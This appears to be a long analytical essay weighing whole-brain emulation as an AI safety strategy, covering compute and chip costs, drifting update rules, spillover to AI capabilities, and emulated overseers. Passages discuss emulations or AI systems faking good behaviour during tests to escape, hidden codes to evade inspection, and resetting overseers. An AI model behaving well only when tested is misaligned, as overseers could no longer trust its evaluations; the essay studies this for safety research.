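*Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* uses the inner layers of networks trained to recognise speech to predict spikes recorded in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys. At some recording sites, the predictions captured essentially all the variation in spike counts that any model could explain, in windows as short as 20 milliseconds. This is impressive, but it is weak support for replacing a monkey's auditory cortex with the network, because the networks were trained on a hearing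 task rather than copied from any monkey. They could match the activity well without working as that animal's cortex does.

The compute needed to replace a brain region is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how much of the region's behaviour the replacement must reproduce. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Carlsmith estimates that deep networks predicting the firing of the retina's output cells need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and even these don't capture everything the retina does. Scaled up to a whole brain, Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second and the networks' figure gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

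### Learning from behaviour alone

AI developers often train a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, which they call distillation. In the most extreme version for brains, a developer would train a single network on what a person says and does. That network might be no larger than a frontier AI model, which djbinder assumes runs on 8 to 16 H100s.

The training signal is abundant for people who write a lot, but it contains much less information than spikes do. An emulated person who talked without pause at 150 words a minute would produce 9,000 words an hour, at about $4.40 a word. A billion words, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier language model, would cost about $4.4 billion.

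A developer could save most of that money by starting from an existing language model and training it further on the person's words. The copy would then be mostly purpose-built AI, and its motives would depend on how well the training had worked. The emulation-first strategy exists because its supporters don't trust training to produce the right motives.

djbinder could not estimate how much distillation would reduce an emulation's cost. The memo's guess is that a distilled model could probably reproduce the next few seconds of a person's responses, at a cost that isn't huge compared with creating the emulation. It is much less confident about how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months or years. To learn that, a developer might have to run the emulation for months or years of its own time. One year at brain speed costs $350 million in chip rental, and it would show how the person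 developed in only one set of circumstances. It would also mean putting an emulated person through a year of experience to generate data, which djbinder regards as a possible source of serious moral concerns.

### What each shortcut stops copying

| Replacement | Training signal | H100s for one copy | What still comes from the person's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons and simple synapses | recordings of single cells | about 12,750, without learning | every connection and its strength |
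| A fitted network for each neuron | simulated inputs and outputs of detailed cells | 25,000 to 55,000, as for the full model | every connection, and how each neuron responds |
| A network for each region | spikes from a running emulation | unknown | the spikes that pass between regions |
| One network for the whole person | speech and actions | perhaps 8 to 16 | whatever shows in behaviour |

Each of these copies the brain's internal workings down to some level and only imitates its outputs below that level. If a replacement part sent exactly the right signals in every situation, the rest of the brain would work as before and the person wouldn't change. But a trained network is reliable only in situations similar to its training data. Simulated data can cover much of what a single neuron encounters but far less of what a brain region might encounter, and no data set covers every situation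 a person might face.

Carlsmith points out that some vision networks sort ordinary photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people do, yet fail on altered images in ways that people don't. A replacement for part of the brain could likewise pass every routine test and then behave strangely in an emergency. Supporters of the strategy want human motives largely because they expect those motives to hold up in unfamiliar situations.

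Given the memory figures above, only the brain models in the last two rows of the table could cost close to a human wage to run. They also copy the least of what causes a person's behaviour. There is therefore much less reason to expect human motives in an emulation cheap enough to compete than in the kind that supporters of emulation describe.

### An emulation whose update rules are slightly wrong

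The most serious loss of fidelity may come from leaving out update rules, which the detailed scenarios already omit. These rules govern how synapses and neurons change over minutes to days, and learning depends on them. Networks fitted to single neurons don't supply them. The network in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, for example, uses only the previous 350 milliseconds of input. According to djbinder, an emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes.

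To find the update rules, researchers would need to observe many neurons before and after they change. djbinder roughly estimates that growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them and then measuring their chemistry would cost $30 to $100 per measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. Computer simulations of the molecules could replace the experiments, but each simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million. djbinder expects people to differ mainly in their wiring, so most of this would be a one-off expense.

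If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulation would probably still be coherent. djbinder expects it to resemble the original person under the long-term influence of a drug, with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. SSRI antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (prescribed for anxiety) impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts memory storage. djbinder also cites a variant of the COMT gene that affects cognitive style, although the effects of single genes on behaviour are usually small and hard to replicate.

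These comparisons are partly reassuring. Millions of people take SSRIs and keep the same loyalties and much the same sense of right and wrong. People also differ in thousands of genes that affect the brain, and nearly all of them have human motives. That would be surprising if motives depended on every molecular detail being exact.

But a drug acts on a brain whose other regulating mechanisms still work, and a person with an unusual gene grew up with it. An emulation would apply the wrong rules to an adult brain that had developed under different ones. Errors could also accumulate. If a rule strengthened some synapses by 1% too much every day, they would be about 2.4 times too strong after three months and about 38 times too strong after a year. If the daily errors were random, they would mostly cancel out, and a typical synapse would be off by about 19% after a year. Real neurons have mechanisms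 that correct runaway synapses, but an emulation would have them only if the modellers got those right too. djbinder warns that wrong rules could push an emulation into states that no living brain can enter, with unpredictable results.

A developer would have to run the emulation for months to detect this kind of drift, and six months at brain speed would cost about $175 million. The ideal comparison would be the original brain, but scanning destroys it. Zanichelli and colleagues score learning on a scale from seconds to years, and they found no existing brain model that scores highly on all their measures.

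### Whether motives tolerate more error than memories do

Supporters can reply that a safe emulation doesn't need to be an exact copy. It should be kind, honest and sensible, but it doesn't need all of the original person's memories. A specific memory may depend on particular synapses, whereas general character might be spread across so many that losing some makes little difference. Daniel Eth's argument that brains tolerate small disturbances supports this view.

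Medical evidence is mixed on whether motives survive brain damage. djbinder notes that patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, and some people with severe amnesia keep their personality. But in one form of frontotemporal dementia, people become callous or impulsive while their memory is still fairly good. So brain damage can affect motives and memory separately, depending on which part of the brain fails.

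This suggests that a developer could concentrate compute where motives are most sensitive to it. One commenter on the 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that calls emulation research net harmful attributes innate human drives to a few thousand small, idiosyncratic groups of neurons outside the cortex. These groups contain a tiny share of the brain's synapses, so a developer could simulate them in great detail with little compute and use models that need less compute for the rest. However, the groups rely heavily on hormones and signalling chemicals, which researchers find hard to record and mostly leave out of their models. Innate drives are also only part of what makes someone trustworthy, since promises, friendships and moral beliefs are learned.

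An animal experiment could test the reply. Researchers could measure how bold, sociable and attentive to its young each mouse is, teach it a maze, then scan its brain and emulate it. They would make several versions of each emulation, with weak synapses deleted, neurons simplified or update rules altered by known amounts, and run them for simulated weeks. If the emulated mice forgot the maze long before their temperaments drifted outside the normal range for their strain, that would suggest motives survive simplification better than memories do. If their temperaments changed first, simplified emulations would be dangerous, since they might seem competent and remember everything while no longer caring about the same things.

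For people, a volunteer could answer the same set of moral dilemmas several times before the scan. This would show how much the person's answers normally vary, and the emulation's answers should not differ from the volunteer's by more than that. Nobody can run either experiment yet, because no mouse has been emulated. In an article from MIT's McGovern Institute, a scientist named Brown says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means, and warns that people could hand over their agency to a digital model that isn't really them.

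### What cheaper emulations would teach other AI developers

Researchers reduce the compute an emulation needs by finding out which details of the brain matter and leaving out the rest. Anyone building AI can use the same findings. Critics call this the spillover objection, and the 2026 post gives the fullest version.

The post predicts that researchers will produce many "partial brain emulations", such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron, before anyone copies a whole person. AI developers are better equipped than neuroscientists to turn these partial emulations into powerful systems, and they have no reason to preserve the human parts. The post estimates that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that only nearly complete success would help. It cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core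 algorithm".

The objection also applies to careful projects that start with small animals. When a commenter argued that an emulated mouse would be harmless, the post's author replied that somebody else could make the mouse's cortex many times larger and train it with machine learning.

Fitted neurons are a small example of spillover that has already happened. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* presents a model designed to reproduce a cortical cell, and its subtitle says the model can also solve "long-horizon tasks". *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes experiments on networks of these ELM neurons that vary the complexity of each neuron separately from the number of neurons. There is no sign that these networks rival the leading AI systems, but in only three years a low-compute stand-in for a brain cell became a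 component that other people build networks from.

djbinder replies that neuroscience has contributed little to AI. Of 20 major ideas in deep learning that the memo lists, only two had strong roots in neuroscience: the neural network itself and the convolutional network, a design for processing images. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The post's author accepts that little has crossed over so far, but thinks this is because emulation research hasn't got very far. Both could be right. A small early project might teach AI developers almost nothing, and a project on the verge of success might teach them a great deal.

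The commenter who described innate drives favours mapping the wiring of whole brains. He argues that a wiring map is a snapshot and reveals little about how the cortex learns, which thousands of studies have already examined. But he thinks it could help researchers understand where human compassion comes from. The post lists wiring maps as research that might do more good than harm, but predicts that any project that reaches a complete human emulation will have produced something dangerous on the way.

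Another commenter doubts that spillover matters, because AI companies are already improving their systems quickly without help from brain research. If governments banned advanced AI, he would fund emulation as the safest thing left to do. The post's author replies that emulation research is AGI research, so it would undermine the ban by producing new algorithms for anyone tempted to break it. This is a hard problem for the strategy, because djbinder thinks emulation is most promising under a long moratorium.

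The objection applies most strongly to attempts to reduce the compute that emulation needs. An efficient neuron model or a working learning rule is useful to everyone, including companies building a different kind of mind, while a map of one person's synapses is of little use to those companies. The commenter who favours wiring maps claims that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor. Programs that run the game efficiently can do so because their programmers understand its logic. If emulations also become more efficient mainly because researchers understand the brain better, the most efficient ones will come from the research that is most useful to rivals.

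Spillover would also shrink the benefit to emulations. If a discovery cut the compute needed for emulations tenfold and for purpose-built AI threefold, emulations' overhead relative to AI would fall only about threefold. A project could try to keep its discoveries secret, but according to the post, an effort this large would probably leak over the many years it would take.

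## How much thinking a lead in time would buy

An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour might still be worth running if it let a developer finish something important before rivals caught up. Salamon makes this argument with the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before the next country. If a developer had a similar lead in emulation and ran its emulations a thousand times faster than a living brain, they would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures.

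On current hardware, a four-year lead would give one emulated mind between 4 and 20 years of thinking. Running twenty such minds in parallel would cost about $28 billion and produce at most 400 years of work. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much safety research has to be done by a single mind, because hired researchers and AI systems can do the rest for far less.

### What the calculation assumes

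If a lead lasts L years and a developer runs n copies at s times the speed of a living brain, then

thinking time for one mind = L × s

total thinking time = L × s × n.

The four thousand years (4 × 1,000) are thinking time for one mind, so the figure doesn't depend on the number of copies. Salamon treats copying as a separate advantage of digital minds. If hardware accumulates for years before the software arrives, developers could quickly fill it with billions of copies. The argument in the abstract of Salamon's related talk relies on both speed and copies.

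The argument needs three things to be true:

- Some hardware can run a brain model a hundred to a thousand times faster than a brain. At a hundred times, four years become four hundred.
- The leading developer has plenty of chips to spare when the software arrives. Salamon states this as a condition, that there is "in fact a lot of hardware".
- The lead lasts for years. Salamon also mentions a lead of some months. Six months would still hold 500 years of thinking at a thousand times brain speed, but only two and a half at five times.

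The section "Whether anyone could keep paying the penalty under competition" covers what happens to the lead as rivals catch up.

### How fast one emulation could run

Every chip has to finish each 0.1-millisecond step of the brain model before any chip can start the next. At brain speed the chips have 100 microseconds per step, and at N times brain speed they have 100/N microseconds.

The 2026 memo behind the 20,000-chip estimate puts the maximum emulation speed at about five times brain speed. Each of the 20,000 H100s holds 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, a chip does about 1.5 billion operations per step, which takes 11 microseconds at its peak 16-bit speed. At five times brain speed, each step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times, each step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone.

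| Speed | Time per step | Thinking time for one mind in four years | On 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 µs | 4 years | possible if programmers arrange the data well |
| 5× | 20 µs | 20 years | neurons take 11 µs, which leaves 9 µs |
| 10× | 10 µs | 40 years | neurons alone take too long |
| 100× | 1 µs | 400 years | a step lasts about one network round trip |
| 1,000× | 0.1 µs | 4,000 years | a step is shorter than a network round trip |

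Five times brain speed is optimistic, because it assumes the chips run at peak speed and leaves little time for reading memory. Even if neurons fire only once a second, the pruned model's memory traffic would limit 20,000 H100s to between one and three times brain speed. To reach five times brain speed, an emulation would also have to run about 325 times as fast as the Fudan group's simpler network ran.

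A developer could run an emulation faster by using more chips. With twice as many, each chip has half the neurons to update and half the synapses to read, so the emulation can run up to twice as fast. A year of the emulation's thinking would still cost about the same, because the developer would pay for twice as many chips for half as long. This works until the chips spend most of each step waiting for messages from each other.

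Waiting may be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. If axon delays mean the chips need to exchange spikes only once every ten steps, they would have 10 microseconds between exchanges at 100 times brain speed and 1 microsecond at 1,000 times.

The amount of computation is harder to avoid. Running one mind at a thousand times brain speed would take about 2.3 million H100s at peak speed for the neuron equations alone. Those chips would draw 1.6 gigawatts, close to the 1.9 gigawatts that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives as the capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Reading the synapses would take 7 to 21 million H100s.

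Specialised chips could help most with memory, because neuromorphic and wafer-scale designs remove most of the delay in reading it. The fast fruit fly simulation on Loihi 2 is encouraging, but its neurons were so simple that it is at most weak evidence about a detailed human emulation.

Physics doesn't rule out a thousandfold speed-up. Each time step would last 0.1 microseconds, long enough for a signal to travel about 20 metres in optical fibre and for a chip running at two billion cycles a second to complete 200 cycles. If the chips exchanged data only every ten steps, the signal could travel 200 metres, enough to cross a large building. But the machine would need millions of chips to stay synchronised at that speed, and nobody has designed one. Designers would also want to know the brain's learning rules before building circuits to run them.

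### How many copies the world's chips could run

The memo takes its figures for the world's stock of AI chips from the *Compute Forecast* in AI 2027, a published scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast projects that the stock will grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The memo uses 40 million for the end of 2026. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of the stock could run 20 copies at the end of 2026 and 50 at the end of 2027.

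More recent estimates are broadly similar. According to Epoch AI, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The same figures imply about 12 million sold by mid-2025. Li found that capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which puts the stock at about 31 million by mid-2026.

As a check, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that chip makers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Adding up quarterly sales at that pace also gives a total of about 31 million by mid-2026. If the pace continues, the total will be about 49 million by the end of 2026 and 120 million by the end of 2027.

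| Date | H100-equivalents sold | Copies on the whole stock | Copies on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | 31 million | 1,550 | 15 |
| End of 2026, if the pace continues | 49 million | 2,450 | 25 |
| End of 2027, if the pace continues | 120 million | 6,000 | 60 |

A billion copies would need 20 trillion H100-equivalents, about 650,000 times the mid-2026 stock. A single emulation running at a thousand times brain speed on H100s would take between a quarter and two-thirds of that stock, because of its memory traffic.

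These counts could be wrong in either direction, because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, while emulations need chips for their memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also counts chips on delivery, before anyone has installed them. The index behind Li's figure for AI agents might be a better guide. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the index includes memory size, memory speed and the links between chips, which also limit emulations. However, it measures theoretical performance, and in a test with one AI model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached about half the predicted speed.

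A lead belongs to one developer, so that developer's own chips matter more than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.19 million at Anthropic and 615,000 at SpaceXAI. With all their chips, these companies could have run 87, 60 and 31 emulations respectively. Twenty emulations would have taken 23% of OpenAI's chips, or about two-thirds of SpaceXAI's.

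Few of these chips are idle. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to serve cloud customers and recommend posts and ads, and the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. The shortage also affects scientific computing. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that only 27 new machines joined the November list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, the fewest in its history, as AI companies bought up memory and other parts. A developer that finished an emulation now would have to take chips from paying customers or from its own AI research.

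### Four hundred years for $28 billion

Suppose a developer with a four-year lead runs 20 copies at five times brain speed. Each copy gets 20 years of thinking, for a total of 400. The 400,000 chips run for 35,000 hours at $2 an hour each, which costs $28 billion. At twice brain speed, which is more realistic given the memory figures, the same money buys 8 years for each copy, for a total of 160.

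The true price would probably be higher. A 30% rise in rental prices raises the cost to $36 billion, and renting so many chips at once might cost still more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one, possibly at a large premium.

A large AI company could afford this, so the more important question is what else the money could buy. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $28 billion is about eleven days of it.

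At $200 an hour, $28 billion pays for 140 million hours of human work. That is 70,000 researcher-years, or 17,500 people for four years. If the emulated researchers kept ordinary working hours, their 400 years would be 400 researcher-years, so hiring people would buy 175 times as much work. A developer probably couldn't find 17,500 good safety researchers or keep their work secret. But it could hire 1,000 researchers for four years for $1.6 billion and get ten times as much thinking as the emulations would do.

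The developer could instead use the same chips for AI. At 8 to 16 chips per instance, 400,000 chips would run 25,000 to 50,000 instances of a frontier model. Such models already do some research work, and Understanding AI describes a big impact on mathematics, physics and cybersecurity. Bogaart and colleagues report an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an openly available model, studied Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, which would pay for 90 seconds of an emulation.

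A growing supply of chips could greatly increase the emulations' total thinking time. If the developer started with 20 copies and increased them 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in chip production, it would have about 780 copies after four years. At five times brain speed, they would do about 4,150 years of thinking in total, at a cost of roughly $290 billion if rental prices stayed constant. That slightly exceeds Salamon's four thousand years, but no single mind would have thought for more than 20 years.

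### Which research needs one mind

Some work goes faster with more people, and some has to happen in order. Suppose a project needs S years of thinking in sequence, D years that a team can divide, and E years of waiting for experiments. A team of n minds at speed s finishes in

time = E + S/s + D/(n × s).

The table applies this to a project of 100 researcher-years, first with no waiting.

| Team | 10 of the 100 years must happen in sequence | 1 of the 100 years must happen in sequence |
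|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hired researchers | 10.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 20 emulations at 2× | 7.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 emulations at 5× | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 emulation at 1,000× | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |

If ten years of the research must be done in sequence, only emulations running at five times brain speed or more finish within a four-year lead, and hiring more researchers doesn't help. If only one year must be done in sequence, the hired researchers finish slightly ahead of emulations running at five times brain speed. The researchers would cost about $440 million and the emulations more than $8 billion. The strategic case for speed therefore depends on safety research containing long chains of thought that people can't divide among themselves.

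People can do much of AI safety research in parallel. They can attack a system to find its weaknesses, check proofs, read papers or test one training method under many settings. AI systems are also improving quickly at work whose results a program can check. Other work has to be done in sequence, such as developing a theory in which each idea depends on the one before, or becoming expert enough to see that everyone has misunderstood a problem. A developer who thinks the main obstacle to safe AI is a missing theory of that kind has the best reason to want fast emulations.

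Mathematics makes this harder to judge. A proof can look like the work of one person thinking for years, yet AI systems already contribute to the field, partly because they can make many attempts and discard the failures. Researchers can also pass on a chain of thought in writing, though the next person takes time to absorb it.

A fast emulation could still think faster than a single AI instance. A model that produces 50 tokens a second would take 100 minutes to write a 2,000-word memo if it used a hundred tokens of work for every token in the finished text. An emulated person who would need three hours at brain speed would finish in 36 minutes at five times that speed. But the model would take only 10 minutes if it needed ten tokens of work per finished token.

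The time experiments take limits every team. Fast minds could watch their AI systems more closely, as Salamon hoped, but they would also have to wait for results. A 30-day training run lasts 150 days for a mind at five times brain speed and 82 years for one at a thousand times. Fast minds would have to spend most of the four thousand years on theory, or on experiments that a computer can finish in seconds.

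Long sequences of thought also rely on the update rules, the part of the brain model that researchers understand least. If random errors changed each synapse's strength by 1% a day, a typical synapse would be off by more than a factor of two after twenty years of thinking. A developer could restart the emulation from a saved copy whenever it drifted too far, but the restarted mind would lose the years of thought that the developer had run it to produce.

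## Uses that need only a few emulations

An emulation costs about 200 times as much per hour as a senior professional, but 1,000 hours of its work would cost $40 million, which a government or large AI company could easily pay for something no living person could do. Supporters of emulation have proposed three uses that might need few copies or few hours: putting copies of a trusted person in oversight or decision-making roles, studying one emulation as a working example of human values, and improving an emulation step by step until it exceeds human ability.

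The table gives a rough budget for each use. The numbers of copies and hours are illustrative, and the costs include only chip rental, at the central estimate of $40,000 an hour. Scanning each person might cost billions of dollars more.

| Use | Copies | Running time | Chip rental | Living people for the same hours, at $200 | What an emulation adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight posts | 12 | 2,000 hours each per year | $960 million a year | $4.8 million a year | one tested person can fill every post, and can forget secrets |
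| Example of human values | 1 | 1,000 hours | $40 million | $200,000 | the same person can face a question afresh many times |
| Step-by-step improvement | 20 at a time | 20 rounds of a month each | $11.7 billion | no equivalent | the operator can change a mind and undo the change |

### Copies of trusted people in oversight posts

Some decisions about advanced AI are rare and important, such as whether to release a new system or shut one down. Supporters of emulation want people of proven judgement to make these decisions, and copying would let one such person fill many posts. Shulman builds on the idea of testing a person repeatedly from a saved copy. Psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software would reveal the saved person's loyalties, which every later copy would start with. The operator would delete each copy after a short period of work and start a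 fresh one, so that experience has little time to change a copy's values.

A copy restored from the saved state meets each test for the first time, whereas a living official would remember earlier tests and could learn what the examiners wanted. The operator can therefore run as many tests as the budget allows. If copies pass n independent tests without a betrayal, the operator can be 95% confident that they would betray their employer in less than about 3/n of similar situations. A thousand two-hour tests would cost $80 million and lower that limit to 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 tests and $2.4 billion. The limit applies only to situations like those in the tests, and only if the copies can't tell that the tests are staged.

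Copies can also erase what they have learned by returning to a saved state, which living people can't do. Shulman suggests that two distrustful states could enforce a treaty against dangerous technology with joint inspection teams of copies from both sides. Any member could raise the alarm alone, and messages to the outside would be short and public, to prevent hidden codes. The teams would return to their saved states regularly, so neither side could use what its inspectors had seen to plan an attack. If two copies inspected each of 50 data centres for 160 hours a year, the chips would cost $640 million.

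For most oversight, living people are far cheaper and already available. Suppose each task is an hour's worth of AI work, which costs about $6 to produce on Redwood's figures, and takes a reviewer ten minutes to check. Ten minutes of an emulated reviewer's time costs about $6,700, so checking one task in a thousand would double the cost of the work. For the same money, a living reviewer could check one task in five. An emulation makes more sense for a few hundred important decisions a year. Spending an hour on each of 500 decisions would cost $20 million.

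Copies of one person also share that person's blind spots, so a committee of twelve copies gives little more protection than a single copy. A varied committee would need a scan of each person, and scanning destroys the brain. A government that emulated its most trusted judge would lose the living judge, and healthy people with good judgement might not volunteer. Dying people might, but they are a much smaller group to choose from.

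AI systems also need not keep memories between inspections, since an operator can start a fresh copy of a language model for each one. Two states would then have to decide whether they trusted an emulated person's motives more than an AI system's, and whether they trusted each other not to have altered the copies.

### One emulation studied as an example of human values

Developers who want purpose-built AI to have human values have no exact description of those values. An emulation would be a working system that had them, and researchers could record every neuron while it made a moral choice. They could then restore the emulation to its state before the choice, change one detail of the situation and have it choose again.

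Eight arguments about a moral question can come in 40,320 orders, but a living person can hear them for the first time in only one. An emulated person could hear them afresh in 200 orders, which at five hours each would take 1,000 hours and cost $40 million. If the person's conclusion depended heavily on the order, AI developers would learn that there was no single considered opinion for their system to copy.

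Researchers could learn much of what an emulation would show about human values from living volunteers. For $20 million they could interview 10,000 people for ten hours each, present arguments in random orders, and measure how much the order matters on average. They would also learn how values differ between people, which they can't learn from one emulation. Language models trained on human writing already contain a lot of information about what people value and how they argue about it, and asking one a moral question costs a few cents.

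The emulation would still add evidence of how one person would have answered under different conditions. But its recordings might be hard to use. Sandberg and Bostrom think researchers could build an emulator without understanding thought. Such an emulator would not show which patterns of activity represent a value. Research on the brain's reward circuits might help AI developers, but most of its results would arrive before anyone had a complete human emulation.

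The most ambitious version would let an emulated person reflect on moral questions for decades. Fifty years of thinking would cost about $17.5 billion and take 25 years at twice brain speed. Over those years, small errors in the update rules could change the values the person was meant to be examining. One person's conclusions also might not represent anyone else's. Studying 100 people for 1,000 hours each would cost $4 billion, plus the price of 100 scans.

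### Improving an emulation step by step

An emulated person of ordinary ability can't match a far more intelligent AI system, so some supporters would start with a faithful emulation and improve it gradually. They hope the result would be more capable than any person but still human in its motives, which would avoid the need to design good motives from scratch. After each small change, the operator could compare the new version with the old one and go back if something had gone wrong.

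Shulman writes that an operator could improve emulations by trying different kinds of education on many copies, or by altering the software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. The operator would use the best performers as the starting point for the next round and delete the others. Shulman expects most of the software changes to leave a copy mentally ill or less able to think.

His version uses thousands or millions of copies. Running even a thousand for a month would cost $29 billion and use 20 million H100s, about two-thirds of all those sold by mid-2026. With the 20 copies in the table, progress would be slow. If one change in 50 is an improvement, a round of 20 has about a one-in-three chance of finding any, so about seven of every 20 rounds would succeed.

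Making someone much more intelligent may also change them more than the errors in a brain model that uses less compute would. Salamon warned that once people start editing brains, the brains "can become inhuman fast". If each improvement has a 98% chance of leaving the person's motives intact, the chance that they are still intact is 67% after 20 improvements and 36% after 50. Testing would catch some failures, but less reliably as the emulation became more intelligent than its examiners and better at noticing tests.

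Supporters can point out that children become far more capable as they grow up without becoming inhuman, and that each version could help examine the next. This argument is reasonable for small gains, such as better education or a good night's sleep before every task. It is less convincing for changes that take a brain outside the normal range of human development.

The improved emulation would also have to be worth running. Doubling its synapses would double the memory it needs and bring its cost to about $80,000 an hour, which would buy roughly 13,000 hours' worth of AI work. At that price, it would have to do something AI systems couldn't do at all. Purpose-built AI is also easier to improve, because developers chose its design and can retrain it. Shulman adds that if a change made emulations more productive but also more likely to go insane or lose their values, competition could force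 operators to adopt it anyway. Step-by-step improvement is therefore safest when operators aren't under competitive pressure.

### Whether emulated people would be trustworthy

The case for all three uses depends on human motives being safer than an AI system's. But people differ a great deal, and many behave worse when they gain power. Psychologists could screen candidates, as Salamon proposed, but their tests predict how people behave in ordinary lives. An emulated person would wake up without their old body, perhaps among dozens of copies of themselves, and would know that an operator could alter or delete them. Nobody knows how a kind and sensible person would react to that after a week or several years.

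The screening might also favour unusual people. Shulman's method works best with someone who accepts deletion, and he argues that such people exist, citing a survey of philosophers. More than a third of those questioned accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their body destroyed and an identical one built elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman also compares a willing copy to a soldier who would give her life for her country many times over, provided that other copies could carry on her projects. Such devotion could make someone a loyal overseer without making them wise, and it could be dangerous if they were loyal to the wrong cause.

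Emulated people can also fake good behaviour. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company tests in virtual worlds before selling her labour. Emma could behave well during the tests to get out, without sharing the company's aims. People have the same worry about AI systems, and an emulated adult would understand her situation from the start.

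Critics of the strategy argue that AI systems may be easier to check than emulations. Both are software, so developers can record everything that happens inside them. But developers choose an AI system's structure and training, while an emulation's structure comes from evolution and one person's life. Developers will also have put far more work into interpreting, testing and correcting AI systems by the time a human emulation exists. This advantage isn't decisive, because developers can't yet read an AI system's motives reliably, but they would have even less practice at reading an emulation's.

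Trusting an emulation also means trusting whoever runs it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, notes that the person who sets up a virtual world for digital people could control it for a long time, for example by building in software that resets it. An AI company that ran its own emulated overseers could restore them to a more agreeable state whenever they objected, so the overseers would need a separate operator, and the company should have no way to edit them.

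Shulman acknowledges that copies with identical, stable loyalties could staff a government's army and police, and could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. The compute required limits this danger for now, since five million emulated police officers would need 100 billion H100s, more than 3,000 times the number sold by mid-2026. The danger would grow as emulations became cheaper to run.

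Defenders reply that emulated people only need to be safer than the alternative. Societies already limit the harm from human failings with courts, audits and divided powers, whereas an AI system might have goals no human has ever had. Shulman advises shaping early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

This reply is most persuasive for short tasks. If an operator resets an overseer every day, resentment and errors from slightly wrong update rules have little time to build up. However, the operator would have to brief the overseer again every morning, and if that took two hours of an eight-hour day, each useful hour would cost about $53,000. Resets offer much less protection when an emulation is meant to reflect for years or become more intelligent, because they would also erase the changes the operator wants.

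### What moral limits would add to the cost

If emulated people have experiences, testing and resetting them may wrong them. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that the company could commit against Emma:

- creating her for its own purposes
- destroying copies of her
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- keeping her under constant surveillance
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
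- stunting her abilities
- denying her any political voice

They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma has moral interests comparable to a person's below 1%, and that even a 1% chance would be enough to require a justification.

Emma is a harder case than the emulations supporters usually have in mind. The company combines scans of thousands of people to make her and tests her copies for about 10 billion subjective years. At $350 million a year, the tests would cost about $3.5 quintillion, so nobody could run them unless computing became vastly cheaper. A faithful copy of one volunteer would need no such training, and the volunteer could agree to the tests before the scan.

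Consent would help but wouldn't settle the matter. Bradley and Saad point out that consent should be informed, which is hard when the tests depend on deception, and that someone whose mind keeps changing may stop consenting. People sometimes agree to be deceived in psychology experiments, so a volunteer might accept staged tests in general without knowing which situations were staged. But the volunteer would be agreeing on behalf of copies who could not leave and might later change their minds.

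Other remedies have similar gaps. Bradley and Saad argue that giving Emma a great deal of pleasure wouldn't erase the wrongs done to her, and that a happy life for one copy can't compensate another that the company deleted. Saving copies instead of destroying them only postpones the question of what to do with them. Pay is better than nothing, but a worker who can't look for another job or easily spend the money is still in a position like a prisoner's. Bradley and Saad don't rule out treating an emulation well, but they think it would be hard to do.

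Paying the emulation a fair wage of $200 an hour would add only half a percent to the $40,000 hourly cost of chips. Running it during sleep and free time would add much more. If it worked 2,000 hours a year but ran continuously at brain speed, each working hour would cost about $175,000, more than four times the cost of running it only while it works.

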